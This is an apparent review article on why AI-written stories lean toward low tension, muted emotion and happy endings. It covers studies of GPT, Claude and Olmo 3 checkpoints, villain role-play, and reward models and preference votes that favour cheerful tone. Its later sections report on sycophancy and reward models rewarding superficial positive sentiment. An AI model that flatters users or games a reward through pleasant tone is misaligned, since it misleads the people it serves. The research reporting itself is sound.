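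Suppose a synopsis of a bank robbery is 40 sentences long, about the average in the study. If the police corner the thieves in sentence 34, the reader spends most of the story wondering whether they will get away, but if that happens in sentence 22 and they escape in sentence 25, nothing is left to settle in the last 15 sentences. Tian and colleagues noticed that setbacks in GPT-4's stories also tended to be brief and quickly resolved. One annotator complained that everything went according to the characters' plans, and that they often settled conflicts by talking or through some "community effort".

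A later OpenAI model showed a similar pattern. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), researchers asked gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot, in which someone who lives in or returns to a small town resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The prompt specified only a length and a nationality. Naming a nationality may have encouraged stories about tradition, but the prompt didn't require the conflict to be minor.

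Low tension and high valence often occur together in these stories, but they are separate properties, so a measure of one can't replace a measure of the other. A story that announces a fatal illness in its first line and ends with the expected death is sad but has little tension. A wedding farce can be cheerful throughout and still leave the reader unsure of the outcome until the last page.

### Happier heroes and balanced vocabulary

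Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, used an older model for a much larger comparison. They had GPT-3.5 write roughly two stories for each of 97,219 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write short stories from one another's ideas. They treated the most frequently mentioned character in each story as the protagonist. They then used a second model to infer what that character was like and scored its descriptions for valence, arousal and dominance using NRC-VAD.

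The scores are standardised, so one unit is one standard deviation across all the stories. For male protagonists in third-person stories, average valence was −0.43 in the human stories and 0.34 in GPT-3.5's. Average arousal was lower in GPT-3.5's stories, at −0.24 compared with 0.30 in the human ones. The largest gap was in dominance, the sense of being in control, which averaged −0.47 in the human stories and 0.45 in GPT-3.5's. Heroes who are in control face less danger, which fits the annotator's complaint about plans that always work.

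The valence of GPT-3.5's protagonists also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.70 compared with 0.99 for human stories. These figures pool variation within and between prompts, and Huang and colleagues say that a rigorous test of variety would need many more stories per prompt. The human stories also came from many authors, while GPT-3.5 wrote all the others, with instructions to write a story that Reddit users would like and upvote.

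Generated stories don't always contain more positive words than negative ones. In *Multiverse of Greatness*, Taveekitworachai, Nimpattanavong and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus write 20 visual novels, which are text-heavy games whose plots depend on the player's choices. In the baseline version, the model received the story outline but not the earlier events, and 7.34% of its words were positive and 7.62% negative. When it also received the earlier events, 8.84% were positive and 6.57% negative.

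Both versions used the same model and outlines, yet the positive share of emotional words rose from 49% to 57%. The material in a prompt can evidently change a sentiment score by several points without any retraining. The study had no human-written games for comparison, and word counts are weak evidence about endings, since a quest full of battles can end happily. An earlier study cited by Taveekitworachai and colleagues examined endings and found that ChatGPT favoured positive ones.

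### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Nobody appears to have repeated the arc count on models from 2025 or 2026. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) criticizes that method because a fixed set of arcs describes only one aspect of a narrative. The study compared whole plots instead, using stories of 200 to 300 words from ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each test compared a reference story with two others to find which had the closer plot. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, it was judged closer about 31% of the time for human writers and between 63% and 90% of the time for nearly all the models. Newer models therefore still repeat their plots, but the test doesn't measure whether those plots end happily.

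There is newer evidence on tension. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, introduced a measure called 100-Endings, based on the idea that a tense story keeps its ending hard to predict. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads a story up to a given sentence and predicts the ending 100 times. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then compares each prediction with the rest of the real story. If $m_{ij}$ is 1 when prediction $j$ after sentence $i$ fails to match and 0 when it matches, the score at that point is

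$$\text{no-rate}(i) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} m_{ij}$$

A no-rate of 0.85 means that 85 of the 100 predictions were wrong. Sui and colleagues repeat the procedure at points from 10% to 99% of the way through the story, and the average is the story's score. They also report an average for the last fifth of each story.

| Source | Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
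| Tell Me a Story (amateur writers) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur writers) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models, pooled | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 | 0.694 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 0.611 | 0.185 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 0.606 | 0.137 |

The ten models came from the top of EQ-Bench, a creative writing leaderboard graded by a language model. That judge rated the models' stories above those from *The New Yorker*, by about 82 points to 79, whereas 100-Endings ranked them lower. The models also varied, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on 100-Endings as the amateurs in Tell Me a Story, so it would be too strong to say that AI stories in general have less tension than human ones.

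Two quiet romances illustrate how the measure captures tension. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a female guest home, looks round her flat and leaves. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong. In a story by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a film star hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. About two-thirds of the way through, the owner invites the star to tea in the back room. At that point the attraction between them is clear, and the no-rate drops to 0.29. Neither story is especially cheerful or sad, and neither ends in a declaration of love, so the difference is in their tension.

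The overall gap in last-fifth scores between the *New Yorker* stories (0.607) and the models' stories (0.215) reflects length as well as authorship. The *New Yorker* stories averaged 3,365 words, while the median story by the ten models was 1,102. Sui and colleagues found that the magazine's stories scored higher in every length band, but the gap was much smaller among shorter stories. Between 1,070 and 1,789 words, the magazine's stories scored 0.325, the models' 0.222, and amateur stories from StoryStar 0.202.

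The checks against human readers were small. Five humanities scholars rated the tension of six model-written stories, and their average ratings agreed with the no-rate on 11 of the 15 pairs of stories. With only six stories, the correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Three of the scholars also judged whether predicted endings matched the real ones. When two scholars agreed, the model judge agreed with them 68% of the time. The judge was least reliable late in the stories, where the differences between sources are largest. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, because the model judge was told to accept a prediction that got the broad direction right, while the scholars had to find the specific event.

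The measure may also partly reflect mood. Qwen3-32B is itself an assistant, and if it usually predicts happy endings, a tragic ending will count as unpredictable even when a human reader could have predicted it. Model-written stories would then score low partly because they end happily. Scoring the mood of the predicted endings would show how much this affects the results.

Other work supports the finding that human writers withhold more from the reader. *StoryScope* (2026) lists late revelation among the features that best distinguish human stories from AI ones. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which human-written endings consistently beat those by language models on surprise and reader preference.

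### Villains who shout

Tension often depends on an antagonist who poses a real threat. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models play such antagonists, using a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, mostly from well-known fiction. A model receives a character profile and a scene, with instructions to play the part as an expert actor.

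Another model then lists the places where the performance departs from the character and rates the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score starts at 5, loses 0.5 for each point of severity and another 0.1 for each severity point of the worst departure, and gains a small bonus for longer dialogues. The average score across the models tested was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

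Excessive niceness is only part of the problem. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 turned their meeting into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had the best villain score, wrote a battle of wits instead. The shouting match probably has lower valence and higher arousal than the battle of wits, but it is less faithful to the two calculating characters. An emotion classifier could label it dark and intense without detecting that it misrepresents them.

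Yi and colleagues think safety training is responsible, because the traits that models portrayed worst in villains, such as deceit and selfishness, conflict with being honest and helpful. The Claude models, which they regard as strongly aligned, also ranked lower at portraying villains than at general chat.

Some of their figures fit this account less well. The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who needn't harm anyone. The further drop to villains was only 0.09. Models also lost slightly more points on loyalty in moral paragons (3.43) than on cruelty in villains (3.33), although loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. Manipulators may simply be harder to write than openly kind or enraged characters, because they have to say one thing while wanting another.

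### Tuning, planning or the choice of comparison

Tian and colleagues offer RLHF as "one possible explanation" for GPT-4's happy endings, since it may push a model towards a positive, helpful tone. Yi and colleagues likewise offer safety training as a hypothesis. Neither study included a base model, so neither could test its explanation. Huang and colleagues, and Sui and colleagues, also compared people with finished assistants.

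Models may also write this way because they lack skill. When Tian and colleagues asked models to find the turning points in a synopsis, GPT-4 succeeded 25% of the time and people 47%. Even when told which arc to write, GPT-4 produced it only about half the time. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that fiction requires a writer to look far beyond the next line and to fit the feeling of each sentence to the whole story. A model that plans badly might well reach the climax too early. But poor planning alone does not explain why models avoid sad endings, since a writer who plans badly can still write a tragedy. The early climaxes and the lack of tragedies may therefore have different causes, and tuning is the more likely cause of the lack of tragedies.

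The human texts also went through selection that the models' first drafts did not. A film synopsis condenses a plot that writers revised and a studio paid for, and editors at *The New Yorker* choose from many submissions. People on r/WritingPrompts answer the prompts that interest them, whereas GPT-3.5 answered all of them. This selection could make the human texts more tense or varied even if tuning had no effect.

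Base models are hard to include in comparisons of generated stories. D K and Hatzel tested three post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 but left out the base model, which wrote incoherent stories and ignored the word limit. Li and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by asking models to continue existing stories instead of writing new ones.

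## What each training stage does to emotion in a continued story

For *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues cut off human-written stories partway through and had four checkpoints of one model continue from the same text. They used the rest of each original story as the human version. Comparing the checkpoints can show at which stage of training the emotion changes, which comparing people with finished assistants can't.

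### How the study worked

Li and colleagues used 3,023 stories of under 5,000 words from *The New Yorker* from 1945 to 2019, 230 from the workshop collection Tell Me a Story, and 100 from StoryStar. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and drew five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut. This produced about 60,000 continuations per checkpoint for *The New Yorker* alone.

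The checkpoints were the 32-billion-parameter base version of Olmo 3 and the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages of the Instruct model its developers made from it. The three tuned checkpoints were instructed to continue the story to its conclusion at about the length of the missing part, keeping its tone, style and narrative voice. A tuned model that changes the story's mood is therefore not following the instruction.

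The GoEmotions classifier, retrained on literary prose, gave each sentence its most likely label. Li and colleagues then grouped the 28 labels into families, including conflict (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust) and a family of surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation. They built the affective charge from these two families because some theories of narrative treat surprise, curiosity and conflict as the sources of tension in a story.

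In one story from the workshops, a painter wakes after an episode in which a painted room seemed to become real. The human author continues with the smell of bacon from the kitchen. Base writes "Something was terribly wrong", and the RLVR model has the painter sit up and feel "strangely refreshed". The affective charge of the whole continuation was 49.4% for the human author, 41.7% for Base and 17.0% for the RLVR model. Li and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their results, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

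### Emotion in the *New Yorker* continuations

The table gives the percentage of sentences in each family. Affective charge is the sum of the first two rows.

| Family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
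| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other emotions | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Affective charge | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors and less than half as many neutral sentences. SFT cut conflict from 46.7% to 10.6% before any preference tuning. This was the largest change to any emotion family. DPO then roughly halved surprise and curiosity, and RLVR changed little.

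SFT accounted for most of the fall in affective charge from Base to RLVR, but DPO produced most of the final shortfall relative to human text. Charge fell by 58.5 points in total. SFT lowered it by 42.6 points, from above the human level to 4.4 points below it, and DPO lowered it by another 14.6. The near match after SFT is partly a coincidence, because the continuations had too little conflict and too much surprise and curiosity, and these errors offset each other.

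When the models received only the first 40% of a story, affective charge was 42.0% in the human text, 42.5% after SFT and 22.6% after DPO, so the whole shortfall appeared at DPO or later. When they received 90%, the charge after SFT was already about ten points below that of the human text.

The other two collections show smaller changes:

| Affective charge (%) | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
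|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 26.5 | 44.9 | 24.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| StoryStar | 23.2 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 | 17.3 |

In the other two collections, Base's continuations contained about as much conflict as the human ones, so SFT had little to remove. SFT lowered conflict from 12.2% to 8.2% in Tell Me a Story and from 9.7% to 8.4% in StoryStar. Conflict collapsed at this stage only in the *New Yorker* stories. But in all three collections, SFT left the affective charge within five points of the human level, and DPO lowered it further.

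Like Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT conversations, the Instruct model may have absorbed some of OpenAI's preference tuning at the SFT stage, before its own preference tuning began. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the SFT examples included many responses by GPT-4.1, which replaced older ones by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The SFT stage also started from a checkpoint that had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces. The DPO stage does not test what human readers prefer, because its pairs came mostly from a strong and a weak model or from a GPT judge.

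*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) tested SWAG, a method in which one model picks a writing instruction for each part of a story and a second model follows it. In the original version of SWAG, the model that picks instructions is trained with SFT and then DPO. This version made the rise and fall of suspense and humour less like that in human texts, and leaving out DPO partly reversed the effect. The result is only weak, indirect evidence of how DPO affects a model that writes stories, because the model that wrote the prose had not been trained with DPO.

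### Less anger, but little extra warmth

Warmth was slightly lower at RLVR than in human text (5.6% compared with 6.4%), which suggests that tuning did not make these stories cheerful. Sadness was higher (10.9% compared with 8.6%), as were fear and nervousness, but by far the largest excess was in neutral sentences. Warmth was higher at RLVR than at Base, but sadness and fear had risen by more.

An average score would still show a positivity bias. If each warm sentence counts as +1, each sentence of conflict, fear or sadness as −1, and everything else as 0, the mean is −0.30 for human text, −0.49 for Base and −0.23 for RLVR, by this reference's own calculation. The RLVR continuations score highest because so much anger is missing, even though they contain fewer warm sentences than the human ones. Among sentences that are either warm or unpleasant, 15% are warm in human text and 16% at RLVR.

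SFT had already raised the mean to −0.24 on the same crude scale, so preference tuning added almost no positivity to these stories, though it did add neutral narration.

Fear, which is usually intense, became more common, so training didn't reduce all intense emotion. Li and colleagues describe their two main families as high in arousal, but confusion and realisation can be quiet. They also tried a much broader definition of charge, which adds fear, sadness and the livelier kinds of pleasure. Under that definition, charge was 62.5% in human text and 45.9% at RLVR, so the drift to neutral doesn't depend on which emotions one counts.

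### How wide is the mix?

The entropy of these shares gives a single figure for the width of the emotional mix. For the human text, the first term is $-0.210 \log_2 0.210 = 0.473$, and the seven terms in table order add up to

$$H = 0.473 + 0.464 + 0.292 + 0.304 + 0.254 + 0.276 + 0.517 = 2.58 \text{ bits}$$

The entropies below were calculated for this reference from the published shares, rescaled where rounding made them add up to 100.1%. The maximum entropy for seven families is 2.81 bits.

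| Entropy in bits | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven families | 2.58 | 1.86 | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Six families, leaving out neutral | 2.40 | 1.49 | 2.33 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Four categories | 1.98 | 1.71 | 1.89 | 1.74 | 1.71 |

By the measure in the first row, Base has the narrowest emotional mix, because 79% of its sentences belong to two families. Tuning widened the mix, and even the RLVR model is closer to human text than Base is. These results contradict the expectation that a base model has the full emotional range of human writing and that an assistant has lost it.

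The second row covers only the sentences that carry some emotion. Among these, the DPO and RLVR continuations are spread slightly more evenly across emotion families than the human ones. Their shortfall in the first row comes entirely from the increase in neutral narration.

The third row uses the four categories from Li and colleagues' main analysis: surprise and curiosity, conflict, neutral, and everything else. Base and RLVR tie at 1.71 bits under this grouping because it combines fear, sadness and warmth into one category, so the spread of RLVR's remaining sentences across them isn't counted. Base is therefore narrowest when emotion is divided into the seven families, but not under every reasonable grouping.

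### Variety that the average shares can't measure

All of these figures pool many continuations, so they can't show whether the model would write something different on a second try. One furious continuation and four calm ones can give the same shares as five that contain the same quarrel. Human text provides no baseline for this kind of variety, because each story has only one original ending. (Li and colleagues did compare the five samples with each other, though on style instead of emotion, and found that they varied less after tuning.)

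To measure variety across samples, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from the smaller 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and calculated how far apart they were in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the Instruct model lost 38% of Base's variety at SFT, another 23% at DPO and 5% in the last stage. A base model can evidently produce a wide range of outputs even when its emotional mix is lopsided.

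The averages also don't show the order of emotions within a story. Li, Kapadia and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B continue stand-up comedy routines and found that it put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas human comedians alternate between setting up a joke and delivering it. The model's routines would score as funnier on average but vary less from segment to segment.

Li and colleagues did measure this rise and fall for changes of topic. They calculated the distance in meaning between each sentence and the one before, then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result was about 0.105 in the human *New Yorker* text, 0.096 for Base, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO and RLVR. The RLVR model's distances were slightly larger than the human authors' on average, but more alike in size. In one story, the human author cuts from a night at the pub to election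 day, while the RLVR model stays in a single brainstorming scene.

Average shares can show one kind of narrowing, in which the mood of a continuation depends less on the story the model received. In human text, affective charge differed by about 18 percentage points between StoryStar and *The New Yorker*. The gap was wider in the base model's continuations, then shrank to about 12 points after SFT and to under four after DPO. After RLVR, all three collections lay between 17.3% and 20.7%. Much of this loss of range between prompts appeared at DPO, the preference-tuning stage.

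### Mistakes by the classifier

The classifier makes many errors. On 1,000 sentences of literary prose it had not seen in training, it found only 53% of the sentences with surprise or curiosity and 52% of those with conflict, but 79% of the neutral ones. GPT-5.5 supplied the reference labels for this test, though three human annotators checked 1,000 of that model's labels and agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.68).

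Li and colleagues argue that such errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. In a simulation, they applied the classifier's known error rates to a true gap of about 20 points between human and RLVR text, which reduced the measured gap to 10.3 points. They also rescored the text using the classifier's full probabilities instead of its top label, and the *New Yorker* gap narrowed only slightly, to 41.1% versus 24.2%.

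This argument depends on the classifier making the same mistakes on human and machine text. Nobody tested that, because the held-out sentences included none of the models' continuations. If tuned models hinted at emotion more often than human authors do, the classifier could wrongly label that text neutral. That seems unlikely, because *StoryScope* found that AI stories over-explain their themes.

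When Li and colleagues corrected the measured gap using the error rates, it grew from 20.3 to 41.3 points, slightly more than the affective charge the classifier had found in the human text. The direction of the difference is credible, but the corrected size is too sensitive to the error rates to rely on.

### Base's very long sentences

Base's figures have a more serious problem. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 498 words in about 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human text and 15 for the RLVR text. Some of these long sentences may be an artefact. The software that split the text began a new sentence only where closing punctuation came before a capital letter, a quotation mark or an opening bracket, so it would count poorly punctuated prose as one very long sentence.

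Sentence length matters because each sentence receives one label, and a longer sentence has more chances to include something emotional. As a rough model, suppose that a sentence counts as neutral only if every 15-word stretch of it is neutral. If 45% of such stretches are neutral, as at RLVR, and each is independent of the next, the chance that a 41-word sentence is neutral is

$$0.45^{41/15} \approx 0.11$$

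Base's actual share was 13.2%. The model overestimates the effect of sentence length, because neighbouring clauses usually share a mood, but it suggests that this effect could account for much of the apparent difference between Base and RLVR. Li and colleagues adjusted for the number of sentences in a continuation, but not for the number of words in each sentence.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison between RLVR and human text, because their sentences are about equally long. The comparison between SFT and DPO is less reliable for *The New Yorker*, where the average sentence shrank from about 23 words to 16. In the other two collections it shrank by less than a word, and affective charge still fell at DPO, by 4.0 points in Tell Me a Story and 7.1 in StoryStar. Those smaller falls are better evidence for an effect of DPO than the larger fall in *The New Yorker*.

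The sampling settings may have made Base's output worse. All the checkpoints wrote at a temperature of 1.2 (higher temperatures make unlikely words more likely to be chosen), but Karouzos and colleagues mention that the recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0. Using the same temperature for every checkpoint is fair in one sense, but it can hurt an untuned model more, because tuning usually makes a model's choices more certain. Some of the wild mix of emotions in Base's stories may come from text that was becoming incoherent.

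### Separating the instruction from the training

As a control, adding the instruction to Base's prompt as plain text lowered Base's affective charge on *New Yorker* stories from 79.0% to 68.9%. SFT's was 36.5%, so the instruction alone could account for about a quarter of the difference between Base and SFT. On the other two collections, the instruction made almost no difference.

The instruction lowered conflict and raised surprise and curiosity, whereas DPO and RLVR ended with less surprise and curiosity than human text. The control doesn't account for the chat format, which Base had never learned to use.

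*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes another way to compare base and tuned models. Both models continue the same partial assistant reply, and only the new text is scored. One could adapt this to fiction by starting the reply with the first sentences of the human continuation. Both models would then start writing mid-story, although only the tuned model would have learned the surrounding chat format.

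The control also showed that the StoryStar figures are unstable. On the stories Li and colleagues matched for the control, affective charge was 37.1% for Base, 31.3% for SFT and 18.0% for DPO, so most of the fall came at DPO. In the main results for the same collection, the SFT figure was 25.5%, and the two stages contributed about equally. StoryStar has only 100 stories, too few to determine how much each stage contributed.

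### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the test on three other model families, comparing only each family's base model with its finished instruction-tuned model. Each cell below gives affective charge before and after tuning, with the matched human figure in brackets.

| Model | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
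| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

Affective charge fell in all nine comparisons, which is good evidence that the direction of the change isn't specific to Olmo. Neutral sentences also became more common in all nine, though in one by only 0.2 points.

Unlike Olmo, none of these models fell far below the human level after tuning. On *New Yorker* stories, they finished within about two points of it. On the other collections they stayed above it, and tuned Llama had more than twice the emotional charge of human text. In general, tuning moves fiction away from the heavy emotion of a base model, but on this evidence only Olmo ended up clearly flatter than human writing.

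Two of the three families date from 2024, and the comparisons can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. A newer study, *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample* (2026), asked models for particular emotional intensities and measured gain, the change in expressed intensity for each unit of change in the request. Faithful control would give a gain of 1. Instruction-tuned models consistently scored far lower, although their replies usually moved in the right direction. Arousal was harder to control than valence.

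That result is partly consistent with Olmo's muted prose. The study suggests that the base model's own tendency to avoid intense text may limit arousal, but Olmo's base model wrote more conflict than people did. The study's printed examples are short conversational remarks, so this explanation may not apply to fiction.

### Does the given opening hold the mood in place?

Every model in the story study continued a human text after seeing at least 40% of it. Li and colleagues point out that this anchors the tone and topic, so they regard their estimates as a lower bound on the effect when models write freely.

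The study's results at different cut points offer little support for the idea that the opening holds the mood in place. If it did, a longer opening should bring the tuned model's text closer to the human text. But the gap in affective charge between human text and RLVR was 20.9 points when the model saw 40% of a *New Yorker* story and 20.0 points when it saw 90%. A short opening might still have an effect compared with no opening, but the study didn't test that.

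Anchoring matters more for cheerfulness. A model that takes over a bleak story near its end has limited room to make the characters happy, whereas GPT-3.5, writing from a one-line Reddit prompt, gave its heroes more pleasant lives than human writers did. The low warmth at RLVR therefore doesn't rule out a tendency toward happy plots in free writing. The shares also pool all the sentences of a continuation, so a short, joyful last scene would barely change them.

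### Is tuning just good editing?

Li and colleagues consider but reject the possibility that tuning acted like an editor, cutting excess emotion and smoothing out erratic prose from a base model that overwrote. They say the tuned model ended farther from human emotion than Base had been, on the muted side. They also say it departs most from the *New Yorker* collection, which is professionally edited fiction.

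Their own figures barely support the first reason. Only the share of neutral sentences ended slightly farther from the human level, going from 15.5 percentage points below it in Base to 16.4 above it in RLVR. The share of conflict sentences went from 26.7 points above the human level to 12.3 below it. By this reference's own calculation, matching the human mix of the seven families would require changing the labels of 38% of Base's sentences, 12% of SFT's, 20% of DPO's and 21% of RLVR's.

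The comparison with an editor therefore fits SFT fairly well, since SFT brought an overly emotional mix close to the human one. DPO then moved the mix away from the human one. The comparison remains plausible for affective charge in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, whose finished models ended near the human level on *New Yorker* stories.

The second reason is stronger. If tuning had taught Olmo to edit like a professional, its continuations of *New Yorker* stories should resemble professional fiction more than the unedited stories on StoryStar, a public website. The continuations had an affective charge of 20.7%, much closer to the 23.2% of StoryStar's human writers than to the magazine's 41.0%. Sui and colleagues also scored the magazine's stories higher for tension than those of leading models, though length explains a good part of that gap.

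Li and colleagues didn't test whether readers liked the results, which is how an editor's cuts would be judged. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare stories by the smaller Olmo 3 models, and it chose the tuned model's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. That fits the view that tuning improves on a base model, but it is weaker evidence that the tuned model's stories are good fiction, because the language-model judge on EQ-Bench also rated AI stories above those in *The New Yorker*.

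## Why preference data and reward models favour pleasant text

A reward model could come to favour pleasant wording in three ways. Judges may like such wording for its own sake. They may also choose a response for another reason, such as clarity, and the reward model may learn to reward the pleasant tone that came with it. Finally, developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which may already have favoured pleasant words before any training on preference data. The first two possibilities also apply to DPO.

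The standard reward formula also works in reverse, turning a win rate into a gap between scores. If response A beats response B with probability $p$, then

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even contest gives a gap of zero, a 60% win rate gives 0.41 and a 75% win rate gives 1.10.

### Votes for a cheerful tone

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Sentiment Control*, a 2025 analysis by Arena, used a Gemini model to sort answers into five classes by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time (score gaps of 0.58 and 1.27). Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every class except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

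A positive tone also had a strong effect in a regression meant to separate style from each model's underlying quality, though Arena cautions that better answers may still tend to be more cheerful. The classifier was told to rate only the chatbot's manner and ignore the mood of the subject, so a tragic story introduced with "What a wonderful idea!" could count as very positive. The votes are therefore good evidence that people like a warm assistant, but not that they prefer happy endings.

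*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an older study, controlled for more features. It used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from hh-rlhf, the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, including which response was more optimistic, friendly, polite or empathetic. With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest features.

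A win rate of 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, less than half the gap between very positive and neutral answers on Chatbot Arena. The two datasets differ, but the comparison suggests that some of the advantage of cheerful answers comes from their other qualities. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a similarly mild effect for responses that validate the user. Across three preference datasets, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

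### Does sentiment raise the reward?

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested whether a reward model picks up such preferences. They compared two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one from before it trained on hh-rlhf and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the training was meant to teach, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the reward:

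$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau \, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not, $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points the feature adds to the reward, and $\alpha_i$ is a separate baseline for each prompt. The five features that raised the reward most were sentiment, harmlessness, protecting privacy, helpfulness and eloquence. Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points before training on hh-rlhf and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2.

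A regression can't establish that the tone itself raised the score, so Revel and colleagues also had a small model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. They looked only at cases where the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. Sentiment was the only feature whose changes had a significant effect. The odds that the reward model newly disagreed with the human choice rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred response became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. A factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% chance of such a disagreement to about 11%.

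Tone therefore had a small effect of its own in this reward model. The model was small, with 435 million parameters, and agreed with the human choice on only 74% of the pairs. For 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the responses in helpfulness or harmlessness, so a minor feature such as tone could decide many close comparisons.

Researchers still treat tone as a problem in newer reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct a bias toward exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that covers seven superficial qualities that can sway a reward model, including sentiment, length and sycophancy.

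### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Both kinds of test start from features that a researcher thought to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by scoring every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma or Llama. Each model scored its whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

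A Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters gave high scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope". It gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime, which suggests it was trained against harmful text. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues then matched the tokens to lists of positive and negative words, one of which rates words from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher, as expected when the question asks for the greatest thing. The researchers learned more by fitting separate lines to the positive and negative words. In eight of the ten models, the reward rose more steeply with sentiment among the positive words. If the slopes were 0.5 for positive words and 0.2 for negative words (invented figures), replacing a word rated 2 with one rated 4 would add 1 point to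 the reward, while replacing a word rated −4 with one rated −2 would add only 0.4.

When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, nine of the ten models showed the same pattern. When it asked for the "worst" thing, negative words received higher rewards, and on average the slope became steeper among them. Only five of the ten models showed that steeper slope individually, so the reversal in sensitivity is less consistent than the original pattern.

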